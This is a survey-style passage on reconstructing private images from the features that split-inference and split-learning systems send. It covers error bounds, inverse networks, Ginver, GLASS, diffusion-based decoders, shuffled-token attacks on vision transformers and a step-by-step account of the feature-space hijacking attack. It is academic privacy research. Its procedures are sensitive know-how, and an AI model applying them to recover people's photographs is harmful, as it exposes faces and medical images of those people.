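In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) state bounds for training records as a ratio of two errors. They divide the root-mean-square error of a reconstruction by that of the best guess from the data distribution alone, so a ratio of 1 means that the attacker does no better than that guess. In the example, the ratio is 0.42 without noise and 0.77 with noise.

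A randomly chosen record is a weaker baseline than the mean. Its error in the example is 2, twice that of the mean, because the guess varies as well as the truth. Dosovitskiy and Brox divide their errors by the average distance between two test images, so a random image would score about 100% and the mean image about 71%. Their reconstructions from the three older features scored between 24% and 38%, well below both.

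A tiny amount of information can yield a recognisable picture if the images in a class are alike. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) found that some MNIST digits were readable from features that had lowered their theoretical bound on the attacker's error by only about 0.5%. They also averaged all training images of each digit, and for digits such as 7, 1 and 0, the average closely resembled the private image. An attacker needs only the label to produce this average. The label is about 3.3 bits of information, which any features good enough for classifying digits must reveal. This works less well for CIFAR-10, where the average of the cat images does not look like any particular cat.

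Evaluating an attack on training records also requires comparing it with the same attack on people whose records the model never saw. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an inversion attack that seemed to improve the precision of guesses about a personal attribute by 22% over guessing from the attribute's overall distribution. Compared with the same attack on people outside the training set, the improvement was only 3%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from a general pattern that also held for people outside the training set.

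### Sharper images and invented detail

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* uses black and white stripes to illustrate how a blurry image can have a lower pixel error than a sharp one. If black is 0 and white is 1, a uniform grey picture is wrong by 0.5 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.25. The same stripes shifted by one stripe width are wrong by 1 everywhere, so their error is 1, yet they look much more like the original.

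Besides the discriminator, the paper adds a perceptual term to the pixel error. Like LPIPS, this term compares the activations that the original and reconstructed images produce in another network, so it tolerates small shifts. The paper tested the combination on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The added terms made the images sharper but raised the normalised error from 15.3% with squared error alone to 19.8% or 21.5%, depending on which network supplied the activations.

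A discriminator could easily catch the two-number decoder, because its pairs $(z, 0.8z)$ all lie on a straight line and real pairs do not. To pass, the decoder has to add variation of its own and return

$$\hat{x}_2 = 0.8z + 0.6\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1. These pairs have exactly the right distribution. But $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the private record, and the error for $x_2$ doubles from 0.36 to 0.72. Diffusion models and related generators aim for this kind of result, a random draw from the images that fit $z$. A perfect draw always has twice the squared error of the conditional mean, which costs 3 dB of PSNR.

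Perera and colleagues measured the trade-off with a single trained system that builds an image in steps. With one step, it returns roughly the average of the images that fit the features, and with 20 it returns a realistic sample. They scored realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are more realistic. On ConvNeXt features, going from one step to 20 improved the FID from 50.75 to 4.19 but lowered the PSNR from 21.87 to 20.78 dB. The loss is smaller than 3 dB, perhaps because the system averages compressed codes of images rather than their pixels.

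Realistic images can also come from badly damaged features. When Perera and colleagues compressed the features heavily and retrained their system on them, the 20-step images had an FID of 10.28, much better than the averages from intact features. But the images' PSNR was only 16.78 dB, so their squared error was about three times that of the averages. Another generator in the same comparison, FeatInv, had the lowest PSNR but the best score on MUSIQ, which measures image quality without using the original. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) found that under strong noise a diffusion model's reconstructions became unrelated to the originals.

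An attacker can get some idea of which details are invented by comparing several images drawn for the same $z$. In the example, $x_1$ is the same in every draw and $x_2$ varies with a standard deviation of 0.6. But agreement between draws doesn't prove that a detail came from the features. If the auxiliary data contained only white cars, every draw would show a white car even if the features carried no colour information.

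### One-to-one maps that resist inversion

If a network is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs produce the same features, its conditional variance is zero in exact arithmetic and a perfect decoder would make no error. This guarantees little in practice because features may be rounded or noisy. If the client sends $x_1$ and $x_2/1000$, the attacker can recover $x_2$ perfectly by multiplying the second feature by 1,000. But if the client rounds its features to two decimal places, the second one becomes 0.00 whenever $x_2$ is between −5 and 5, which is almost always. The attacker can then do no better than guess $0.8x_1$, with an error of about 0.36. Noise has a similar effect, because multiplying the feature by 1,000 also multiplies its noise by 1,000.

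Inversion can also be accurate when the feature is not one-to-one. A feature that discards $x_2$ completely is not one-to-one, but if the correlation were 0.999 instead of 0.8, the error for $x_2$ would be only 0.002. Whether inversion works depends on how much the inputs that the attacker cannot tell apart differ from one another, and on how common those inputs are.

Hwang and colleagues tested stability with one-to-one linear maps that had as many features as the input had pixels. They added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 and varied how unevenly each map preserved different patterns of change across the pixels. As the maps became more uneven, their lower bound on the error rose, and on normally distributed data the best possible attack had an error close to that bound. On images, a search worked better for the even maps and a trained inversion network worked better for the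 uneven ones. A search that tries to match $z$ exactly has to invert even very weak signals, whereas a network trained on squared error learns to ignore them.

### A lower bound for every attacker

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derived a limit that no attacker can beat on average, even one who knows the client model and the data distribution. They assume that the client adds normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its features. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the noise-free features with respect to the $d$ pixels, the Fisher information matrix is

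$$I(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} J(x)^{\top} J(x), \qquad \mathrm{dFIL}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\, I(x).$$

The Fisher information is large when a small change in the image moves the features much more than the noise does. Diagonal Fisher information leakage (dFIL) summarizes the Fisher information matrix as one number.

Under the older Cramér–Rao bound, the mean squared error is at least $1/\mathrm{dFIL}(x)$, but only for unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions of any given $x$ average to $x$ over the noise. Trained inverses are biased towards the mean, so the bound doesn't apply to them. In the noisy example, $I(x)$ has a 1 for $x_1$ and zeros elsewhere, so dFIL is 0.5 and the bound is 2. A trained network has an average error of 0.59, and even a blind guess has an error of only 1.

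Later work on split inference still relies on the unbiased version. *InfoDecom* (2025) gives $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ as the limit on a reconstruction attacker's error when describing a defence it uses for comparison, and *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) uses the Cramér–Rao bound to define its strongest adversary. Bourne and Allison point out that an earlier study of training records marked an error of 1 as perfect privacy. Its pixels ranged from 0 to 1, so an attacker who answered 0.5 everywhere would have an error of at most 0.25.

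Maeng and colleagues removed the restriction with the van Trees inequality, which also counts what the attacker knows beforehand:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dFIL}(x)] + \mathrm{tr}(S)/d}, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p(x)\, \nabla \log p(x)^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix $S$ measures how tightly the data distribution $p$ constrains an image. In the example, $\mathrm{tr}(S)/d$ is 1/0.36, or about 2.78, so the bound is 1/(0.5 + 2.78), or about 0.31. The bound holds, but it is only about half the true error.

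The bound requires smooth client layers, so Maeng and colleagues replaced functions that have sharp corners with smooth ones. It also requires a smooth data distribution, which real images lack, so they added noise to the images and estimated $S$ with a trained model. On CIFAR-10, the bound held when this noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. At 0.01, the estimate failed and an attack beat the estimated bound. Even a correct bound covers only the average over all images, and an attacker may do much better on some of them.

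In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a tighter version. The 2023 bound adds up the information over all directions before inverting the sum, so one well-preserved direction can hide the loss of another. The new bound inverts the whole matrix first:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

For the noisy example it gives 0.59, exactly the error of the trained network. Hwang and colleagues also derived a bound for features without noise, where the 2023 bound drops to zero. This noiseless bound counts only the directions that the client model discards, and gives 0.18 for $z = x_1$, again the exact error. Both bounds match the error because the example is linear and normally distributed.

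On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no tested attack had an error below the bounds, but for deep, trained client models the errors were often far above them. The attacks may have been too weak, or the bounds may miss part of what makes deep features hard to invert. One weakness of the noise-free bound is that it averages over images before identifying discarded directions. A network that discards different details in different images may therefore appear to discard nothing, which makes the bound zero.

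The noise-free bound also depends on the threshold for counting a direction as lost. Estimates from real data rarely show a direction as completely lost, so Hwang and colleagues counted it as lost if its strength was below a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's. With a threshold of a hundredth, attacks broke the bound. They also derived what is, to their knowledge, the first bound on LPIPS error. It held in their tests, but it barely changed as the number of features fell below the number of pixels, so it is of little use for judging which of two such client models is safer.

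## Inverting intermediate features when the model can be queried

In split inference, a curious server operator can often query the finished client model $f$ simply by installing the client software on its own phone, submitting images of its choosing, and recording the features that reach the server. In *DecoyFace*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) assume this access for face recognition split between device and cloud, because they consider it realistic for deployed devices.

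### The inverse network

He and colleagues introduced the basic attack, which they called the inverse network. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol without access to the client model's architecture or weights. It runs its own images through the client model, trains an inversion network to reconstruct those images from their features using squared pixel error, then decodes the victim's features in a single pass. The inversion network's design does not have to resemble the client model's.

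He et al. tested this on two small classifiers. The MNIST digit classifier had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier had six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The device ran only convolutional layers, which is usual because the other layers are too demanding for it.

The attacker trained on the classifier's training set, on other images from the same distribution, or on random noise. For comparison, He and colleagues also tested an attacker that had the client model's weights and searched for each image separately. The table lists PSNR in decibels, then SSIM.

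| Split after | Search with known weights | Inverse network, similar images | Inverse network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 39.7 / 1.00 | 40.7 / 1.00 | 14.8 / 0.72 |
| MNIST, layer 2 | 15.1 / 0.60 | 20.8 / 0.80 | 7.7 / 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 37.6 / 1.00 | 49.0 / 1.00 | 48.6 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 19.5 / 0.69 | 19.4 / 0.68 | 12.8 / 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 6 | 13.4 / 0.16 | 14.0 / 0.22 | 12.4 / 0.04 |

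The inverse network did at least as well as the search in almost every case, although the attacker using it knew less about the model. The network had learned from examples what digits and photographs look like, whereas the search was only set up to favor smooth images. When trained on noise instead, the network lost this advantage and did worse than the search except at the first CIFAR-10 layer.

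That exception probably occurs because the features there are a linear function of the pixels, with 64 filter outputs at every position in the image, so a rule that inverts the layer for noise also inverts it for photographs. But the same reasoning should apply to the first MNIST layer, where noise gave only 14.8 dB.

Using the exact training set instead of similar images made little difference at most split points, but after the sixth CIFAR-10 layer it raised the SSIM from 0.22 to 0.31, just above the 0.3 that He and colleagues require for a recognisable image. He, Zhang and Lee use a more lenient test in the journal version, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, where an image is recognisable if either its PSNR is above 10 dB or its SSIM is above 0.3. Every entry in the table passes, including the sixth-layer search results, which the 2019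 paper describes as hardly recognisable.

An attacker can also use its queries to train an imitation of the client model and then run the search on the imitation. This did worse than the inverse network at four of the five split points, with 28.7 dB against 49.9 dB at the first CIFAR-10 layer. Of the paper's methods, only the imitation still applied when the attacker could not query the model.

### Why late layers are harder to invert

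An early convolutional layer computes many outputs from each small patch of the image, so the decoder has many values from which to reconstruct each small area. Later layers combine larger areas, and information is lost along the way. Activation functions set negative values to zero, and pooling summarises neighbouring values without keeping their exact positions. Training also does not push the classifier to preserve details that do not affect its answer.

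Later features can be harder to invert even when they contain more numbers than the image. In *Ginver*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier modelled on that of He and colleagues and reported the size of its features. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values. The first layer outputs 65,536 numbers, and the sixth still outputs 8,192, more than twice as many as the photograph. The later features are harder to invert because of which images produce indistinguishable features, not because there are too few numbers.

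Fully connected layers are harder to invert because each output depends on the whole previous layer, and there are usually far fewer outputs than inputs. He and colleagues tested their query-free attack on the MNIST classifier, moving the split point one layer at a time, and found that reconstruction quality dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer. They recommend keeping at least one such layer on the device, but the device must then also run all the convolutional layers before it.

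Ren and colleagues measured the effect of depth in ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, using a newer decoder. They took features from one block in each of ResNet-50's four groups of layers. The last column gives the share of reconstructions in which a vision-language model identified the same main object as in the original.

| Features from | PSNR | Classified correctly | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
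| Group 1 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Group 2 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Group 3 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Group 4 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

Most of the loss in reconstruction quality occurs in the last group, after which only pooling and the final classification remain. A device that runs half the network therefore gains very little protection from the extra computation. Searches with known weights deteriorated faster than the trained decoder, and the best one in this comparison fell from 27.9 dB in the first group to 11.6 dB in the last.

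The classification column somewhat overstates the leak, because the server finishes the computation and so already has ResNet-50's prediction for the photograph. A reconstruction harms privacy through what it shows beyond the label, such as a face in the background.

### Training without any images

Yin and colleagues removed the need for auxiliary images. Their attacker collects features that clients have sent and trains the inversion network $G$ to reproduce those features. For each observed $z$, it minimises

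$$\lVert f(G(z)) - z \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(G(z)),$$

where TV is the total variation penalty from the search attack. In effect, Ginver trains one network to do the search for all targets at once.

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of this loss directly. Without them, Yin and colleagues estimate it from queries. They take the current reconstruction $\hat{x}$, add small random changes $\sigma\delta_1, \dots, \sigma\delta_n$, and ask the client model for the features of each altered image. With $D(\hat{x}) = \lVert f(\hat{x}) - z \rVert^2$, the estimate is

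$$\nabla D(\hat{x}) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, D(\hat{x} + \sigma\delta_i).$$

Changes that increase the mismatch get large weights in the sum, and the attacker moves the image in the opposite direction. With $n = 50$, this takes 50 queries per image at every training step. Yin and colleagues set aside 12% of CIFAR-10, or 7,200 images, to supply the training features. A single pass through them would take 360,000 queries, which someone monitoring the service would almost certainly notice.

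With queries alone, the SSIM of the reconstructions stayed above 0.8 for features from the fourth activation layer, on both CIFAR-10 and FaceScrub faces. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer were unclear. Knowing the weights improved them, giving a median SSIM of 0.703 for CIFAR-10 and 0.651 for faces.

Yin and colleagues did not compare Ginver, their query-only attack, with any other because, they said, no earlier attack worked without auxiliary data. But He and colleagues' noise-trained network also needs no auxiliary data. It reached an SSIM of 0.29 at the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, so Ginver looks like a real improvement, although the two studies trained their classifiers separately.

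Excluding training time, the trained network recovered 100 CIFAR-10 images from the deepest split in 0.68 seconds, compared with 446 seconds for the search.

### Borrowing a face generator

*GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GLASS, an attack that replaces the smoothness penalty with a generator. The attacker trains StyleGAN on public faces, or downloads a trained copy, and searches its outputs for a face whose features match the victim's. The attacker first adjusts the random vector from which StyleGAN generates a face, with a penalty that keeps the vector typical of those used in training, and then adjusts the separate style codes that control each of StyleGAN's layers, which allows finer corrections.

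This is still optimisation-based inversion. It needs no image-feature pairs, but in its main form it needs the client model's weights, and each search in the experiments ran for 20,000 steps. At deep split points, the search also tends to get stuck on the wrong face. GLASS++ therefore adds a trained encoder that turns features directly into style codes, which the search then refines.

Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that classified faces in 64 × 64 pixel photographs as attractive or not. At the third block, the inverse network of He and colleagues reached an SSIM of 0.685 and GLASS++ reached 0.833. The test used only 40 images, but the gap is wide. When Li and colleagues replaced the generator trained on CelebA faces with one trained on FFHQ, a collection with more varied ages and backgrounds, the SSIM of GLASS++ fell to 0.727, still above the inverse network's.

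Losing access to the weights seems to reduce reconstruction quality more. GLASS can search without gradients by querying the model, but *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) measured only 15.2 dB for that version on CelebA at the earliest of three split points, and 14.5 dB at the latest. A generator like this also suits faces better than photographs in general, because faces share a layout that it can learn.

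### Decoders built from image generators

Recent decoders use Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on a very large and varied set of images. It works with compressed codes of images, and its own encoder and decoder convert between pixels and codes, so the attacker only has to learn to turn features into a suitable code.

In FIA-Flow, the method of Ren and colleagues, one network first predicts a code $h_0$ from the features. Decoded directly, $h_0$ gives a blurry picture, since it resembles an average more than the code of any real photograph. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion, learns to correct it. If $h_1$ is the true code of a training image, Ren and colleagues draw a straight line between the two codes,

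$$h_t = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and train the network $v$ to predict the direction $h_1 - h_0$ from points on that line. This technique is called flow matching. To reconstruct a private image, the attacker takes a single step, $\hat{h}_1 = h_0 + v(h_0, 0)$, and decodes the result.

The correction barely changes the pixel error. On ResNet-50's last group of layers, the first network alone reached a PSNR of 20.4 dB and the complete system 20.3 dB. But ResNet-50 correctly classified only 4.4% of the uncorrected images, compared with 36.8% of the corrected ones. Taking ten small steps instead of one lowered the PSNR to 19.2 dB and raised the share of images with the same main object as the original from 18.0% to 38.3%. Some of the added detail must be invented, but it evidently shows the right kind of thing more often.

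FIA-Flow needs few training pairs. When the training set was reduced from 4,096 pairs to 128, PSNR on the same deep features fell only from 20.3 to 19.0 dB. Accuracy fell from 36.8% to 27.7%, though not steadily, since 256 pairs gave a better result than 1,024. Ren and colleagues, who ran these tests, report that an earlier diffusion attack called DIA used 40,000 pairs. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) collected 5,000 to train an ordinary convolutional decoder on the image features of a vision-language model. FIA-Flow's count excludes the images used to train Stable Diffusion, but the attacker does not have to collect those, and querying the client model 128 times would attract no attention.

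Perera and colleagues changed both the starting point and the correction. A single predicted code says nothing about how uncertain the prediction is, so they predict a normal distribution of codes and draw a starting point from it:

$$h_0 = \mu(z) + A(z)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard random noise. The mean $\mu(z)$ is the average code of images with features $z$. The matrix $A(z)$ says how far the codes spread around it and which neighbouring values vary together. For the two-number record used earlier to illustrate blur, this distribution would have mean $0.8z$ and standard deviation 0.6 for the hidden number, which is already the right answer. Images are more complicated, so flow matching then moves the starting point towards the code of a realistic image.

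Their correcting network also receives the features, while FIA-Flow's receives only the current code. A network that receives only the code can learn to turn the predicted codes as a group into a realistic set of images, but a particular code is not guaranteed to produce an image that fits its own features.

Perera and colleagues tested these changes separately on the ConvNeXt classifier, using LPIPS, where lower is better. The full method scored 0.171. Starting from the mean alone gave 0.262, and withholding the features from the correcting network gave 0.212. Replacing the predicted spread with one fixed noise level gave 0.175, so predicting the spread, the most elaborate part of the method, contributes the least.

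They also retrained FIA-Flow on their own 68,410 pairs of ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 pixels. It scored 0.201 with one step and 0.186 with five. Its one-step images had the better PSNR, 21.9 against 20.8 dB. So the newer method is only modestly ahead of FIA-Flow.

| Attack | Access to the client model | Training data in the main experiments | Work per private image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse network | Queries before training | Pairs from a whole dataset, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 | One pass |
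| Ginver | Weights, or queries throughout training | Clients' features without images, 7,200 sets for CIFAR-10 | One pass |
| GLASS | Weights, or many queries per image | 122,074 public faces for the generator | A new search |
| GLASS++ | Weights | Public faces and their features | One pass, then a search |
| FIA-Flow | Queries before training | 128 to 4,096 pairs, plus Stable Diffusion | One pass |
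| Perera and colleagues | Queries before training | 68,410 pairs, plus Stable Diffusion | 20 network evaluations by default |

### Vision transformers and shuffled patches

Perera and colleagues' method, like ordinary convolutional decoders, assumes that each feature sits in the same relative place as the part of the image it describes. A device running a vision transformer can easily break this assumption, because the transformer's layers treat an image as a set of patches whose order does not matter.

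Leggio and colleagues studied ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. It represents each patch as a token of 768 numbers and adds a code for the patch's position before the first layer. The device runs some of the network's blocks, shuffles the tokens, and sends them to the server without the permutation. The server can still classify the image, but an ordinary decoder no longer produces recognisable pictures.

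Their attack, SARA, restores the tokens' order before decoding. The attacker computes tokens for its own images, shuffles them, and trains a classifier to predict each token's original grid position. A linear classifier was almost perfect on tokens from early blocks but much worse on later ones. A small transformer stayed accurate across all blocks, perhaps because it processes all the tokens together and can use the relations between them.

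SARA then puts each token in its predicted position. If two tokens have the same predicted position, it keeps the one with the more confident prediction and drops the other, which leaves a gap in the grid. A second network fills the gaps by predicting missing tokens from those present. The attacker trains it by hiding tokens at random and penalising errors in its predictions. A convolutional decoder turns the completed grid into an image. With this pipeline, reconstructions from shuffled tokens were about as good as those from ordered tokens at most split points.

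The attacker needs the tokens of its own images before they are shuffled, because it must label each training token with its original position. It can get them easily if the client model is public, such as ViT-B/16, by running the model itself. A private model behind an interface that returns only shuffled tokens would make the first stage harder to train. Leggio and colleagues also gave their attacker a quarter of the ImageNet training set, about 320,000 images, and retrained every part for each split point.

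Sending fewer tokens protects the image better because it removes information. The device can drop $r$ random tokens after each block, or merge the $r$ most redundant ones into others. Either way, $196 - kr$ image tokens remain after $k$ blocks. With $r = 40$ and four blocks on the device, the server receives 36. Leggio and colleagues chose $r$ at each split point using an index that balances the classifier's remaining accuracy against the damage to the reconstruction. With these values of $r$, accuracy stayed close to normal, but for ViT-B/16 the quality of the reconstructions fell substantially only at the later split points.

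Results for a second model, MAE-B/16, show that depth alone does not protect the input. It has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but its initial training task was to fill in hidden image patches, not to classify images. Reconstructions from its ordered or shuffled tokens were nearly as good after late blocks as after early ones. Even when the device dropped three quarters of the tokens, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every split point. Training a network to restore images rewards keeping details that a classifier learns to discard. A late split therefore does not reliably hide the input in the many systems that run such general-purpose networks on the device.

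### The decoder as a service

The service that Perera and colleagues propose would show a person the scene behind a camera's alert. It would also let the server's operator run new analyses that the features were not designed for, by applying an existing vision model to the image reconstructed by a decoder on the server. The camera's software would not need to change.

They tested this with models that had never been exposed to ConvNeXt or its features. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects in an image, scored 65.9% in mean average precision on their reconstructions and 11.7% on those of a plain decoder. A vision-language model identified the same main object in 74.5% of cases with their reconstructions and 39.0% with the plain decoder's.

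Ren and colleagues ran a very similar test to measure privacy loss. They trained FIA-Flow on ImageNet, used it to reconstruct photographs from another dataset, COCO, and ran an object detector on the results. At the looser of two matching thresholds, the detector found 69.0% of the objects it had found in the originals. Both an operator offering the service and an attacker would want that figure to be high.

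## The feature-space hijacking attack on split learning

Pasquini and colleagues introduced the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), in which the server uses its control over the client's gradients to train the client model to produce features that the server can already decode.

Write $\theta$ for the client model's weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $g$ for the gradient that the server sends for a private input $x$. In the simplest form of training, the client then makes the update

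$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} g .$$

In honest training, $g$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the features. The client cannot tell which loss $g$ came from, so if the server computes $g$ from a different loss, the client's updates lower that loss instead. The server does not need to know the client's layers, because the client computes their derivatives (the matrix in the formula) itself.

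### One round of the attack

The server abandons its half of the agreed network and trains three networks of its own. A pilot encoder $\tilde f$ turns images into features of the same size and shape as the client's. A decoder $G$ turns the pilot's features back into images. A discriminator $D$ takes features and estimates the probability that they came from the pilot rather than the client. The server's training data are unlabelled auxiliary images $a$ from the same domain as the private ones. The server does not need to know the clients' classification task.

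Each round runs as follows:

1. The client sends the features $f(x)$ of a private batch, as usual.
2. The server runs a batch of auxiliary images through the pilot and the decoder, and updates both to lower the reconstruction error $L_{\tilde f,G} = \lVert G(\tilde f(a)) - a \rVert^2$.
3. The server updates the discriminator to lower $L_D = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(a))\big) + \log D(f(x))$. This loss falls as $D$ gives the pilot's features a probability closer to 1 and the client's features a probability closer to 0.
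4. The server computes $L_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(x))\big)$ and sends the client the gradient of this loss with respect to $f(x)$. The loss falls as the discriminator mistakes more of the client's features for the pilot's.
5. The client continues the backward pass and updates $f$, as it would in honest training.

After enough rounds, the client's features look like the pilot's, and the server decodes them with the network it trained in step 2:

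$$\hat{x} = G(f(x)).$$

The decoder has never trained on the client's features, so the attack depends on how closely they come to resemble the pilot's.

The loss in step 4 gives the client model very little gradient when the discriminator easily recognises its features. If $u$ is the discriminator's raw score and $D = \sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, then $\partial L_f/\partial u = -D$. When the discriminator classifies features as the client's with $D = 0.001$, the gradient has a magnitude of only 0.001 and the client model barely changes. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein loss, in which the discriminator returns an unrestricted score, the client model is trained to raise it, and the derivative with respect to the score is always the same size. They also penalised the discriminator for changing too steeply. These two changes made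 the attack faster and much more stable.

The same method works on U-shaped split learning. The server feeds arbitrary inputs to the client's last layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and sends its own gradient to the client's first layers. The attack also applies to SplitFed learning, in which many clients train in parallel and regularly average their client models. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it could work better there, because the discriminator would train on larger batches.

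### Matching distributions without matching functions

Ideally, the attacker's loss would compare $f(x)$ with $\tilde f(x)$ for the same private image $x$, but the server cannot compute $\tilde f(x)$ without $x$. The discriminator compares only two collections of features, so it cannot detect whether $f$ maps each private image to the features that the pilot $\tilde f$ would produce.

Suppose a private record is a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The pilot returns $x$, and the client model has learned to return $-x$. Both sets of features have the same distribution, so no discriminator can tell them apart. The decoder has learned to return its input, so it reconstructs every record as $-x$. Its mean squared error is 4, while always guessing 0 would give an error of 1.

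Pasquini and colleagues say the discriminator enforces a "topological matching" of feature spaces, but they do not prove that this leads to the right function. Two things probably make that function more likely. First, the distribution of images is much less symmetrical than a bell curve. The negative of a face photograph does not look like a face, so if a client model inverted brightness, a good discriminator could detect it from the features. Second, convolutional layers tie each feature to a region of the image, which makes it hard for the client model to turn one face into a completely different one.

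The design of the attacker's networks also matters. Pasquini and colleagues kept the pilot shallow to give the client model a smooth function to approach, and made the discriminator the deepest of the three networks. At the earliest split point, the pilot has only two convolutional layers, with no nonlinearity between them. Their experiments used different architectures for the pilot and the client model because the server is assumed not to know the client's, but the attack ran significantly faster when the two were similar.

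Some reconstructions contain the kind of error this loose matching allows. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which introduces a rival attack called FORA, reports that FSHA captured fine detail but noticeably shifted the colours of some images. A client model that turned red cars into blue ones could still pass the discriminator, because blue cars are also common.

### Four datasets and four split depths

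Pasquini and colleagues first gave the server auxiliary data from the same collection as the private data. The client held the training part of each dataset and the server held the validation part, with no images in common. They attacked a residual network at four split points and measured the reconstruction error throughout training.

Reconstructions of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images became accurate within the first 1,000 rounds. Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 1,623 classes with few examples of each, took about 2,000 rounds, and CelebA faces took about 3,000. At 64 images per batch, one pass through CelebA's 162,770 training photographs takes about 2,540 rounds, so the attack needed little more than one pass. In any later pass, the server could decode the client model's output for every private photograph.

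The split point mainly affected the speed of the attack. The final errors were almost the same at all four depths, and the reconstructions were very accurate even at the deepest split. Depth gives much more protection against passive attacks on trained classifiers. Under FSHA, the client model never learns to classify, so extra layers add computation for the client without training the model to discard details.

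The tested networks may make FSHA look more effective than it is, because none of the four splits forced the client model to compress its input. At the deepest split, a 64 × 64 colour photograph, which has 12,288 pixel values, becomes an 8 × 8 grid with 256 features at each position, or 16,384 numbers. The experiments therefore do not show how well FSHA would work on a network that sends far fewer numbers than the image contains.

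### Auxiliary data that differ from the private data

A real attacker is unlikely to have a random sample of the client's data. Pasquini and colleagues attacked CelebA with UTKFace as auxiliary data, and then swapped the two. CelebA's celebrities are mostly white and within a limited age range, while UTKFace covers several ethnic groups and ages from 0 to 116. In both cases, the reconstruction error was nearly the same as when the auxiliary data came from the client's dataset. With only CelebA as auxiliary data, the server still reconstructed UTKFace's infants and greyscale photographs, neither of which CelebA contains.

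In another test, they removed one digit at a time from the server's copy of MNIST and left the client's data unchanged. They ran the attack ten times, for 15,000 rounds each. The error for the missing digit was usually only slightly higher than for the others. Zero was the exception, probably because its shape is hard to build from parts of other digits, but the reconstructed zeros were still recognisable.

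A harder test used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, as the private data and STL-10, which has 10 classes, as the server's auxiliary data. About 95% of the private classes were missing from the server's data. The reconstructions had altered colours and lacked some details, but still resembled the originals. FSHA also reconstructed images from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 skin-lesion images, when the server had only the 900 less varied images in ISIC-2016. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such reconstructions could be used to re-identify patients.

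These results suggest that the pilot and decoder learn a general way of encoding shapes and textures that also works on unfamiliar objects. But in every test, the two datasets contained the same broad kind of image. Infants and adults have the same facial layout, and the strokes in a missing digit also occur in the other nine.

### Inferring one attribute

To infer only one attribute of each record, the server can replace the decoder with a classifier $C$. It trains the pilot and $C$ together on auxiliary images labeled with that attribute, and uses the discriminator as before. Once the client's features resemble the pilot's, the server applies $C$ to them. Pasquini and colleagues gave $C$ a single linear layer, which forces the pilot to separate the classes clearly.

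They tested this on the binary attribute that the face datasets label as gender. Using different combinations of CelebA and UTKFace as private and auxiliary data, the server inferred it correctly for more than 90% of the private photographs, in fewer rounds than full reconstruction took. The result is also evidence that the matching worked. If the client model had swapped the features of men and women, the discriminator might still have failed to tell the two collections of features apart, but $C$ would have been wrong almost every time.

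In a second test, the server had to identify the person in each photograph from the AT&T collection, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people. It reached perfect accuracy within a few rounds. The server needs labelled photographs of the 40 people beforehand, which limits the threat.

### What the server needs

FSHA requires an active server that has images from the right domain, because the pilot needs suitable images to encode. UnSplit, a passive attack, was designed to work without such data.

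The attack also needs enough training rounds, and the server can influence how many there are. Clients usually rely on the server for accuracy figures, so it can report poor results and ask them to keep training. When clients take turns training the same client model, one that joins late may start with a version the server has already hijacked, so the server may be able to reconstruct even that client's first batches.

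Finally, the client must accept the gradients without checking them. The client can, on its own, reduce the distance correlation between inputs and features or add noise for differential privacy, but neither has reliably stopped the attack.

### Why the client cannot simply test its model

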